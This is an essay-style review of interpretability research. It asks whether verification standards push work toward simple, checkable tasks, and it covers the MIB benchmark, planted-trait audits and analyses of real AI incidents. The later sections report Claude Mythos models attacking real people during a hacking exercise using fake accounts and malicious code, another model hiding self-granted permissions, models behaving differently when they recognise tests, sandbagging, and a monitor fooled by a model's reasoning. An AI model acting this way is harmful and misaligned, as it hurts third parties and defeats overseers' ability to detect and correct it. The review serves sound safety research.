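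*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on how language models handle syntax, annotated 140 mechanistic papers and found more than 80 specific methods. The two most common were probing and behavioural tests, neither of which shows how a model computes anything. This suggests that no single strict method had become compulsory, but causal evidence wasn't necessarily rare, because many papers probably used probing or behavioural tests alongside ablation or patching.

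None of this rules out an effect on researchers' choices, but the claim then depends on what people feared, which published papers can't reveal.

### The circuits in one survey

The syntax review selected papers by topic, so it can't show what researchers study in general. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides a broader but much smaller sample of seven circuits and the models they came from.

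| Year | What the model does | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text | Two-layer toy model and GPT-2 small |
| 2022 | Completes a sentence with the indirect object | GPT-2 small |
| 2023 | Predicts the next argument name in a program's documentation | Four-layer toy model |
| 2023 | Completes "from 1732 to 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small |
| 2023 | Chooses a pronoun that fits a stereotype about a profession | GPT-2 small |
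| 2024 | Makes a verb agree with its subject | Pythia-70M |
| 2024 | Does arithmetic with two numbers | Llama 3 8B |

This tally includes each row of the survey's table once and uses 2023, the year of the first public version, for the study of years, where the survey gives 2024. GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) appears in four of the seven rows, and only one model has more than a billion parameters. In every case, the model only has to produce the next word or number, so a researcher can score it by comparing a few possible outputs. The stereotype circuit is the closest to a social harm, but its output is still a single pronoun.

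Seven studies are too few to support percentages for the whole field. Rai and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete, and it omits a 2023 study of a 70-billion-parameter model that they discuss in the same section. A list of circuits will also miss most work on deception, because researchers usually study deception with probes or steering. The tally therefore shows where people have found circuits, which is only part of what the field has studied.

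The models in the table don't get smaller as calls for rigour increase, and the largest is among the most recent. The tasks are equally clearly defined throughout.

Researchers also studied easily checkable subjects long before they studied circuits. Barez and colleagues describe a 1991 study that tracked the internal state of a simple recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained probes to detect syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, for which a person or a computer program can supply the right answer. This work came before anyone tested a circuit for completeness, which counts against the prediction that researchers turned to checkable subjects after standards rose.

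Rai and colleagues also give a practical reason for choosing such tasks. They advise beginners to pick a behaviour that the model performs accurately, because poor performance may mean there is no clear mechanism to find. This is good advice under any standard of proof, but it rules out most of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, at least in a model as weak as GPT-2 small.

### Why GPT-2 small was still in use in 2026

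Researchers kept studying the same models long after much better ones were available. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used sparse features to study how GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification (IOI). In October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested circuit-discovery methods on four previously studied tasks, three on GPT-2 small and one on the four-layer toy model.

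The October study is the clearest case in the record of a verification standard keeping researchers on an old model. The team needed tasks with a published reference circuit so that it could check whether the methods recovered the right components. A shortage of hardware doesn't easily explain the choice of model, because the team used H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, repeated its experiments with 30 random seeds, and allowed up to half an hour for each run.

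It's also a special case, because the team was testing methods. Testing a method on a circuit that is already known makes sense, and it doesn't show a lack of interest in unknown mechanisms. The worry is that researchers will keep testing methods this way and not go on to study those mechanisms. The IOI circuit also isn't a very reliable answer key. It failed the hardest completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran, so a method could score lower for finding parts they missed.

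### How a benchmark can fix a field's subjects

*MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is an attempt to replace ad hoc comparisons with a common test. A team of 23 researchers, mostly at universities, presented it at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. One of its two parts scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding where a model stores a concept.

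For the second part, suppose a researcher thinks they have found where a model represents the carried one in addition. They give the model 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replace the relevant activations with those from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the researcher is right, the model should omit the carry and answer 32 instead of 42.

To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues first measure how much of the model's behaviour it recovers:

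f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The scores are logit differences, and f is 1 when the circuit matches the model. A larger circuit usually does better, so they measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then calculate how far the resulting curve strays from 1:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

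Here k is the share of connections in the circuit. A perfect method would have a distance of zero, and random circuits have a distance of about 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the benchmark. The last column below gives the distance for attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the importance of every connection at once.

| Task | GPT-2 small's accuracy | Llama's accuracy | Distance for circuits in Llama |
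|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 92% | 71% | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0% and 10% | 96% and 88% | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour | 6% | 92% | 0.09 |
| School science questions, easy | 3% | 93% | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard | 3% | 79% | 0.18 |

The model and the method are the same in every row, but the circuits for hard science questions are 18 times as far from Llama's behaviour as those for IOI. Llama is worse at IOI than at the science questions, so its ability doesn't explain the gap. Someone who wants a convincing-looking circuit has reason to avoid science questions, even though they are easy to score because each answer is one of four letters.

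Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because other researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two tasks because they were less studied. They describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". They also warn that if everyone works on the same tasks, researchers may keep improving scores on a narrow set of examples without learning much about other cases.

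A benchmark can have this effect even if no one forbids other subjects. Suppose a student has invented a new way to find circuits. *MIB* already provides prompts, altered versions of those prompts and scores for competing methods, and testing on it gives her a score that reviewers recognise. To test her method on sycophancy instead, she would have to write the prompts, rerun the competing methods and persuade reviewers that the comparison is fair. Once she publishes her *MIB* results, the next student has one more method to beat there. Public leaderboards also offer a little recognition.

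IOI had already become a standard test in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how researchers used it to check whether existing tools would work on Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Others reduced the task to bare symbols, so that a one-layer model with two attention heads could solve it.

*MIB*'s entry rules also favour certain subjects. Every prompt has a fixed altered version, and the model should be able to do the task well. For the part about concepts, Mueller and colleagues discard any example the model gets wrong, though they suggest a later version could try to explain failures. Deception would be hard to fit into this format because nobody knows which words to change and the interesting examples are often the ones where the model misbehaves.

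*MIB* gives academics a reason to use models larger than GPT-2 small, which can do only one of the benchmark's four tasks and so can't produce a full set of scores. But it also ties them more closely to tasks with one right answer.

Insisting on exact measurements would undo some of that. Exact patching requires a separate run for every connection in the model, which takes so long that Mueller and colleagues applied it only to GPT-2 small, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and a specially built model with a known circuit. A reviewer who required it would confine researchers to models of about that size, and the resulting circuits wouldn't necessarily be better. On IOI in Qwen, the exact method did worse than the best approximation, with a distance of 0.49 compared with 0.01. That may be partly because the team had to use fewer examples for the exact method, and partly because it tests each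 connection separately and can miss the combined effect of several.

*MIB* includes the IOI task because people were already studying it, so the benchmark can't have caused that earlier focus. But it may help sustain it.

### Anthropic moves the other way

While academics were standardising circuit tests, the best-known laboratory in the field was abandoning full decomposition. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team wants its research to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

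One reason is that Anthropic needs to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models. Another is that people may soon learn less from what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will have to examine their internals to follow it.

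Lindsey also points out that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The company has to investigate such incidents and explain their causes to the public.

These reasons concern what models now do and what Anthropic needs to know about them. The team had published on its own website for years without depending on outside reviewers, but its main goal then was to break models down into components and explain how they interact. So freedom from peer review wasn't enough to shift its focus to diffuse behaviours. Google DeepMind's team, which made a similar change a year earlier, was also responding partly to new kinds of misbehaviour.

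A defender of the thesis could reply that complete understanding was a strict standard the team had set for itself, and that Anthropic studied broader subjects once it relaxed that standard, as the thesis predicts. But in Lindsey's account, the need to investigate misbehaviour came first, and the team changed its approach to meet it. Public explanations can leave out motives, though, and disappointment with full decomposition may have made the change easier.

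### Cheaper explanations

Several ordinary facts about research, including who has access to which models, could explain much of the pattern without standards. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, while outsiders still can't examine the weights of Claude or GPT-6. Limited access explains why academics seldom study deception in the most capable models, but not why they would choose GPT-2 small over a better public model.

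Tools explain more of that choice. TransformerLens, a free library originally developed by Neel Nanda, lets researchers record a model's activations and replace them while the model runs. Sawant and Krejčí note that it gives detailed access to the GPT-2 family and reduces the need for expensive hardware. A student who chose GPT-2 small in 2022 could start patching activations almost immediately.

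That advantage has since become much smaller. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how models handle conflicting facts. It used the library's versions of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, as the original study had, and added Llama 3.1 8B. The extra model required some computing time but not a new set of tools. The team did have to consolidate and partly rewrite the original code, which was scattered across several versions, and that kind of chore makes well-studied tasks attractive.

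Experiments on small models also run quickly. Sawant and Krejčí report that one early automated method takes about eight minutes to find the IOI circuit from 50 examples on a single graphics processor, and that a newer method takes about five seconds. At that speed, a researcher can test an idea and abandon it within a day.

This suits researchers who have little time. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the paper, cites a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small from a 2023 hackathon. Hackathons usually last a few days, which is hardly enough time to define a concept such as deception. Rai and colleagues wrote their survey partly for new doctoral students. Its worked example of a circuit study is IOI in GPT-2 small, and people often begin their research with the examples they learned from.

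Researchers' beliefs about neural networks also shape what they study. If Cammarata is right, years of work on sparse autoencoders grew out of a mistaken belief that networks were tangled rather than a demand for proof. Hendrycks and Hiscott's explanation, that some people simply like tidy mechanisms, is harder to test but may well be true.

Finally, the field is young. Lan and colleagues think it was healthy for researchers to begin informally, while nobody knew what good practice looked like, and that there is only now enough experience to write guidelines. People in a new field tend to start with simple cases. If that were the whole explanation, researchers should move on to harder cases as they gain experience. They have done so more with models than with tasks.

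Compute, tools and short projects are good explanations for why researchers study small models. They explain the choice of crisp tasks less well, because researchers who moved up to Llama kept studying arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The need for a right answer explains that choice better, but even a loose test needs some way to score the result. A researcher who runs a single ablation, without checking completeness or minimality, still has to say whether the behaviour got worse. Much of what looks like the effect of strict standards may therefore come from measuring anything at all.

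### Comparing laboratories with universities

Comparing laboratories with universities seems at first to support the thesis. Anthropic publishes on its own site and investigates real cyber incidents. Cammarata published on Goodfire's site and discusses models with up to trillions of parameters. Academics who face peer review compare methods on models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, using tasks with one right answer.

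These groups differ in much more than their reviewers. An industry laboratory has far more computing power than most universities, can examine the internals of models that outsiders can't, and employs people who need to know why its product malfunctioned. Any of these differences could produce the same contrast, and they would remain even if Anthropic had to submit all its work to conferences or if conferences abolished peer review.

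One way around this is to look at people who have neither reviewers nor a large computing budget. The documentation circuit in Rai and colleagues' list appeared in 2023 as a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The post could have been about anything, but it covers a four-layer model and a task with a single correct word. The hackathon circuit is similar. These examples suggest that removing reviewers changes the choice of subject little when resources are still scarce, although forum readers can be demanding too.

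Some researchers used small models even though their companies had the computing resources for large ones. Anthropic's August 2026 study of interference between connections used a one-layer model, and OpenAI's researchers trained their readable models from scratch on simple Python tasks. Both teams chose small models to understand something completely, not to satisfy reviewers.

These are individual cases, and someone could pick others. A deeper problem with the comparison is that papers published on a company website don't necessarily face a lower standard. Lan and colleagues think that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checks that the wider community lacks. Colleagues who know the field may also be harder to satisfy than conference reviewers who don't. Anthropic asks readers to treat its informal notes as preliminary, which implies that it expects more from its finished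 papers.

The thesis's prediction about timing has the weakest support, because crisp tasks came before strict tests and nobody can say when the tests became compulsory. Stricter venues may contain more crisp work, as the thesis predicts, but the available comparison can't separate the effect of strictness from that of compute. Anthropic's recent work gives some support to the prediction that people outside peer review are freer to study diffuse behaviours, but its earlier work gives very little. A narrower version of the thesis holds up better. To check whether a method recovers the right mechanism, researchers need a mechanism that someone has already described, and this keeps them on old tasks.

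### A study that could identify the effect

A better test needs a rule that changes on a known date in one place and not in another. Suppose one conference begins to require causal tests for every claim about a mechanism, while a similar conference doesn't. People who can't see the date or the venue would label each submission as crisp or diffuse. The effect of the rule would then be:

effect = change in the share of crisp work at the stricter conference − change at the other conference

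As a hypothetical example, if the crisp share rose from 60% to 75% at the stricter conference and from 60% to 68% at the other, the estimated effect would be 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both conferences equally, such as a new model or cheaper chips.

It wouldn't remove the effect of researchers moving between conferences, so the study would also have to follow the same people over several years and track their rejected papers, forum posts and computing power. Part of this work is already routine, since Sawant and Krejčí recorded the size of the models tested in their literature review. If some venues adopted the standards that Lan and colleagues propose before others did, the study could use the date of adoption.

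An experiment could give a clearer answer. A fellowship programme could ask each applicant for two proposals, one on a clearly defined mechanism and one on a diffuse behaviour. It would tell a random half that their final report must pass tests of faithfulness and completeness, and the other half that a carefully argued case study would be enough. Each applicant would then choose one project. Because they would choose before reviewers could reject anything, a difference between the groups would show the effect of expectations alone.

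The programme could also assign large or small computing budgets at random. If the strict requirement drove people away from diffuse projects only when budgets were small, the cheapest remedy would be to keep the requirement and pay for more computing.

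## Whether diffuse, safety-relevant behaviours can be verified

If researchers can test claims about deception or withholding against a strict standard, the standard alone doesn't keep those subjects out of interpretability research. Several teams have tried. Some narrowed a behaviour until it had a right answer, others planted the answer themselves, and a few investigated real misbehaviour with no answer to check against.

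### Withholding, cut down to a choice between A and B

A model can withhold information by refusing openly, replying vaguely, or writing a long report that leaves out one awkward fact. In a November 2025 note from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied a narrow case, which they call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a simple multiple-choice question correctly, but it often picks the wrong option if the user first suggests that they will use the answer to do harm. The team chose this case because it was simple to trigger, easy to measure and unambiguous.

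The test used 129 questions with two options each. The model answered all of them correctly without the harmful statement and 48.1% correctly with it. The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true, or it might have found the right answer and flipped it just before answering, or something might have stopped it from finding the right answer at all.

To test the first explanation, the team used a feature that normally marks correct answers. Under harm pressure this feature was weaker than usual, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. So the model usually seems to have had the answer, if this one feature is a good measure of what it knows. The team also ruled out the explanation that the model flipped its answer at the last moment, because the fault appeared earlier. In ordinary questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct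 option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, those heads were often already attending to the wrong option.

That left interference, which the team traced to a single feature. In other texts, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative, so they named it "refuse and redirect". When they steered against the feature by subtracting it from the model's internal activity, accuracy rose to 93%.

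The team calculated how much pairs of features raise or lower a head's attention, with 1,000 random pairs for comparison. Refuse-and-redirect interacted strongly with features that detect harmful phrases, at 3.4 standard deviations below the random average. It barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature, which one would naturally guess it suppresses. The heads seem to avoid whichever option looks more harmful, which is presumably the true one.

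If so, making the wrong option look more harmful should make the model choose the right one again. The team strengthened the harm feature on the wrong option, and accuracy rose to 81%. Weakening the harm feature on the right option didn't consistently help, perhaps because the model assesses harm across many layers. The features also didn't capture some of the relevant activity. A strict reviewer would call this explanation incomplete, like the one for the indirect object circuit, but it is supported by interventions with large effects and by a test it could easily have failed.

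Claude answered 62 of the 129 questions correctly, or 48.1%, which is about what guessing between two options would give. That is odd, because a model determined to keep answers from a dangerous user could score zero by picking the wrong option every time. The average could hide a mixture, with some answers always withheld and others always given. But the muddled attention that the team found suggests a less deliberate process, in which a habit of refusal interferes with looking up the answer. Goel and colleagues had hoped to learn whether the model reasons in several steps about how to withhold answers. The mechanism they found doesn't require the kind of planning that mostly concerns people who worry about deception.

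The narrow task kept the gap between the information a model has and what it says, and it yielded a cause that researchers can switch off. But it excluded open-ended withholding, such as leaving an awkward fact out of a report. That omission produces no wrong letter to count, so scoring it would require a list of everything the model should have mentioned. The mechanism may also differ with the motive, since a model under harm pressure is declining to help someone who has announced bad intentions, not hiding its own mistake from its developer.

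The team looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found signs of it when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, and when users request a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a genuine one. They present these findings as starting points. They also don't know where the behaviour comes from, since the base model, which hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, answers every question correctly despite the harmful statement.

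### Planting the answer

Researchers can also study a diffuse behaviour without narrowing it, by training it into a model so that they know the right answer in advance. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that grade answers during training, even where those networks grade badly. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. Their methods included inspecting SAE features, searching the training data and testing the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model. It had access to neither the internals nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show how much access to the internals helped the other teams.

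The blinding makes this a strict test in a way that most circuit studies aren't, because auditors who don't know the answer can't bend the analysis towards it and can be shown to be wrong. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, already knew a simple rule that solved their task. But a successful audit verifies a whole investigation, including the people and all their tools, on one model with one objective. It is harder to tell which tool was responsible for the success.

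Others have since extended the format. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies it to models that deliberately perform below their ability, and *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason to distrust some of the successes. Most planted traits come from narrow fine-tuning, which means further training on examples that all share one theme. The team ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after this training and calculated, at each of the first five tokens:

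trace = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

The trace revealed the theme even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. When the team added the trace to that model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about cat coffee.

They tested 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each with a planted behaviour. An AI agent that saw the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A crude subtraction can therefore do very well on such models without any account of how the behaviour works.

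The team suspects the trace comes from overfitting, because removing it made the model worse on its training examples and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the trait less well. That complicates the comparison, since a tool might fail on the mixed version only because the trait is weaker.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this by holding each trait's strength roughly constant. They planted three harmless traits in open models of about a billion parameters: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods for each trait and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed the trait about equally often. Most were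 within six percentage points of a reference version. They also excluded models whose ordinary output revealed the trait from their main results.

One of the seven methods was meant to be realistic, so the team worked the trait into data from a normal stage of the original developer's training instead of adding a separate training stage at the end.

Across the 61 models, the tools' success at reading a trait depended heavily on how it had been trained in. The realistic versions were often among the hardest to read, and models that had learned the trait from another model's transcripts were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no training method was reliably the easiest to read, because the order changed with the trait, the interpretability tool and the base model. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the team excluded them from the main comparison. Results from a small model trained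 to like submarines can't establish how readable deception would be in a large one. But if two models behave alike and one is far easier to read, a tool's score partly reflects how the trait was trained in.

### How an answer key becomes a streetlight

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one tool finds 80% of the traits planted by narrow fine-tuning and 20% of those that came from ordinary training, while a second tool finds 55% of each. On a benchmark where nine in ten models come from narrow fine-tuning, the first tool scores 74% and the second 55%. On an evenly split benchmark, the first scores 50% and the second still scores 55%. Researchers who use the first benchmark will improve the wrong tool, even if their tests are strict and blinded.

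More realistic planting would reduce this problem, and Szablewski and colleagues have released their models so that others can try it. But researchers would still only be able to plant traits they can describe. A preference for Italian food has a clear trigger, and a judge can tell whether the preference appeared. To plant deception, researchers have to decide in advance which statements count as deceptive, to whom, and in what circumstances, which already settles much of what made deception hard to study.

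A tool's failures on models with planted traits are perhaps more informative than its successes, because a tool that can't detect a theme present in every training example is unlikely to detect a subtler one. There are exceptions, because a model that learned its trait from another model's transcripts could be harder to read than any model whose trait arose naturally.

### When a good score depends on recognising the test

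Researchers studying a real model have no known correct answer to check their findings against. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found no misaligned behaviour of the kind it was measuring in its staged scenarios. But the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well because it had detected the test.

If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, then suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. When Anthropic's researchers steered against directions in the model's activity associated with being tested, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

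The experiment required only a direction, a scored behaviour and a comparison, not a circuit or a full definition of evaluation awareness. The result is strong evidence that the original score of zero depended on something inside the model that the scenarios hadn't controlled, but weaker evidence about what that was. Subtracting a direction might reduce the model's evaluation awareness, but it might also damage the model's judgement, which can cause misbehaviour too. The natural control is to subtract random directions of the same size. If they also produced a rate of 8%, the experiment would show only that the model is fragile.

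The 8% figure also isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users, because the scenarios were still artificial and nobody can tell how much recognition remained after steering. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that an alignment test has to show what a model will do when it gets the chance, not just what it can do, which is enough for a test of abilities. The institute tried its own alignment tests on three Anthropic models, including Sonnet 4.5.

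The steering method came into wider use at Anthropic. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on measuring evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words and another on inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness.

### Whether a model believed its targets were simulated

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas" and stated that they were simulated.

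When a model wrongly concludes that it can carry on, the obvious explanation is an honest mistake. The alternative is motivated reasoning, where the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Few claims about a model are more diffuse than a claim about which explanation is correct, because no component corresponds to "honest mistake" and no label in the transcript gives the answer.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the claim by changing what the model knew. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary,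 and separately asked it about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied all the responses, so nobody could be harmed.

If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, it should have stopped as evidence accumulated that the maintainer was real. With about four edits, it began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 edits it did so in every sample. The team then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is alarming, but the instruction prevented attacks in the other 22, while the evidence alone had never stopped them.

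So the experiment refutes a simple version of the honest mistake explanation, in which the model's stated view of the maintainer determined what it did, without any access to the model's internals. Six of the seven models tested showed a similar gap, but when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three.

The team also collected 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction.

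A serious weakness remains because the re-runs were simulations, and a model could correctly suspect this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. As models get better at spotting tests, this kind of experiment may stop working on the models for which it is most needed.

### What counted as internal evidence

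Anthropic's October assessment followed one in September of four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic had said in July that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

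In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The copies had the same abilities and saw the same evidence, so something about the situation must have changed how the model interpreted it.

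Anthropic also looked inside the model with two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in a paragraph of ordinary text. Anthropic explains that it is hard to know whether such a description is good, so a second network reconstructs the original activations from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, and an NLA's description can include invented details. The other tool, the template lens, is simpler and measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

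When both tools pointed to similar concepts, Anthropic treated this as meaningful evidence that the model's activations contained those concepts, but not as proof of what the model was doing with them. For Mythos 5, the company concluded that the tools "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. Interpretability therefore played a modest role in the kind of case its supporters have long had in mind. Anthropic put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with those.

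Some of Anthropic's other conclusions are firmer. The Mythos 5 system card says that, according to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an earlier case involving Mythos Preview. The model gave itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and added a comment that made this look like routine tidying. Features for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active, and a tool that puts activations into words described a cleanup to avoid detection.

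Two methods agreed there too, but the value of agreement depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each wrongly reports concealment in 10% of innocent cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of those cases. If the same quirk of the activations misleads them both, they could be wrong together in as many as 10%, in which case the second method would add nothing. Two tools that read the same activations could easily share some errors. Agreement between an internal tool and an experiment like AISI's would be more convincing, because the two have less in common. Researchers could use planted-behaviour models, even unrealistic ones, to measure how often two tools make the same mistake.

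AI judges can also introduce shared errors. Both investigations relied on language models to classify what Mythos 5 had written, and no one could check every label by hand. Anthropic also found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The company therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, since a judge that is slightly too lenient will often be lenient in both conditions.

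### Claims that nobody can check yet

Both organisations found that newer models attacked much less often, but disagree about the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic's September results have a similar problem. In a replica of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a separate re-creation of the software-library incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

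Researchers could build on the Sonnet 4.5 experiment by steering the newer models against evaluation awareness and checking whether the attacks return. A large rise in attacks, with no similar rise from steering in random directions, would support AISI's worry. No change would support Anthropic's explanation, but only if the steering had removed the awareness, and there is no independent measure of that.

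Intentions are even harder to verify. An experiment can show that a model's stated reason didn't determine its action, or that a concept associated with concealment was present when it acted, without showing that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Mythos 5's answers under questioning contradicted one another, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed, but Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being misleading.

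Nobody can verify that a model lacks such behaviours either. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment. It argued that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model, an argument that a Redwood Research post examines. Testing such an assessment on models with deliberately planted misalignment can provide a rough catch rate, but only for misalignment that resembles what people planted. For Mythos 5, a later and different model, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the September incidents.

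A reviewer could still require researchers studying deception to state a prediction before the experiment, change something inside the model or in the evidence it sees, include a control, and confirm the result with a second method that is likely to fail in different ways from the first. The harm-pressure study and AISI's re-runs would meet much of this standard, so it needn't exclude diffuse behaviours. Also requiring a complete mechanism would exclude the harm-pressure study, and requiring an answer key would exclude any study of misbehaviour that arose by accident.

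## How ease of measurement directs research in other sciences

In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan told the story of a drunkard who looks for his house key under a street lamp, some distance from where he dropped it, because the light is better there. Kaplan thought this "drunkard's search", now usually called the streetlight effect, spoiled much of the work in behavioural science.

The joke about a drunk and a streetlight goes back at least to the 1920s. In a similar Persian story, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. The joke works because the drunk is obviously being stupid. Scientists mostly aren't stupid, so anyone presenting evidence that they search this way also has to explain why a sensible person would.

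### A game with five mountains

The economists Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) propose a possible explanation in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In their model, each person in a group chooses twice among projects of low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each kind is, but not which project is which. In the first round, people take turns and can see what others pick, but they learn what the projects are worth only after everyone has chosen. Anyone who picks a project gets its full value, even if others pick it too.

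When people don't know the value of any project, they spread out, because no project looks better than another and each new one they try could help everyone choose better the second time. If they know in advance that one project has a low value, they spread out over the rest, and if they know that one has a high value, they all choose it. Problems arise when they know that one project is fairly good.

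Suppose there are five people and five projects, with values from one of the paper's examples. Each project has a 20% chance of being worth 15, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 70% chance of being worth nothing, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. If the group learns that one project is worth 6, someone who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 on average. They have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would bring them 9 more than the known one in the second round. Their expected gain is only 1.8, less than the 2.4 they give up, so it's better for them to stay with the known project.

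But the other four people could switch to the new project too, so each would also gain 1.8 on average. By exploring, one person would lose 0.6 overall and give the others a total of 7.2. If everyone considers only their own gain, nobody explores and each person ends up with 12. If they had known nothing at the start, they would have spread out and averaged about 14.6.

In general, a person stays with the known project when:

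M − E > p × (H − M)

M is the value of the known project, E is the average value of an unknown one, H is the high value, and p is the chance that an unknown project has it. A group of N people still gains from sending out a first explorer when:

N × p × (H − M) > M − E

The streetlight effect occurs when both conditions hold. In this model, people stay where they are because the benefits of exploring mostly go to others. They aren't confused, their information is accurate, and, unlike in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, no employer pays them a bonus for measurable work.

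Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 180 people recruited through a laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60% chance of being a topaz, a 20% chance of being a ruby and a 20% chance of being a diamond, with values such as 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In a third of the 720 rounds, players began with no information. In another third they could see where a ruby was, and in the rest they could see where either a topaz or a diamond was.

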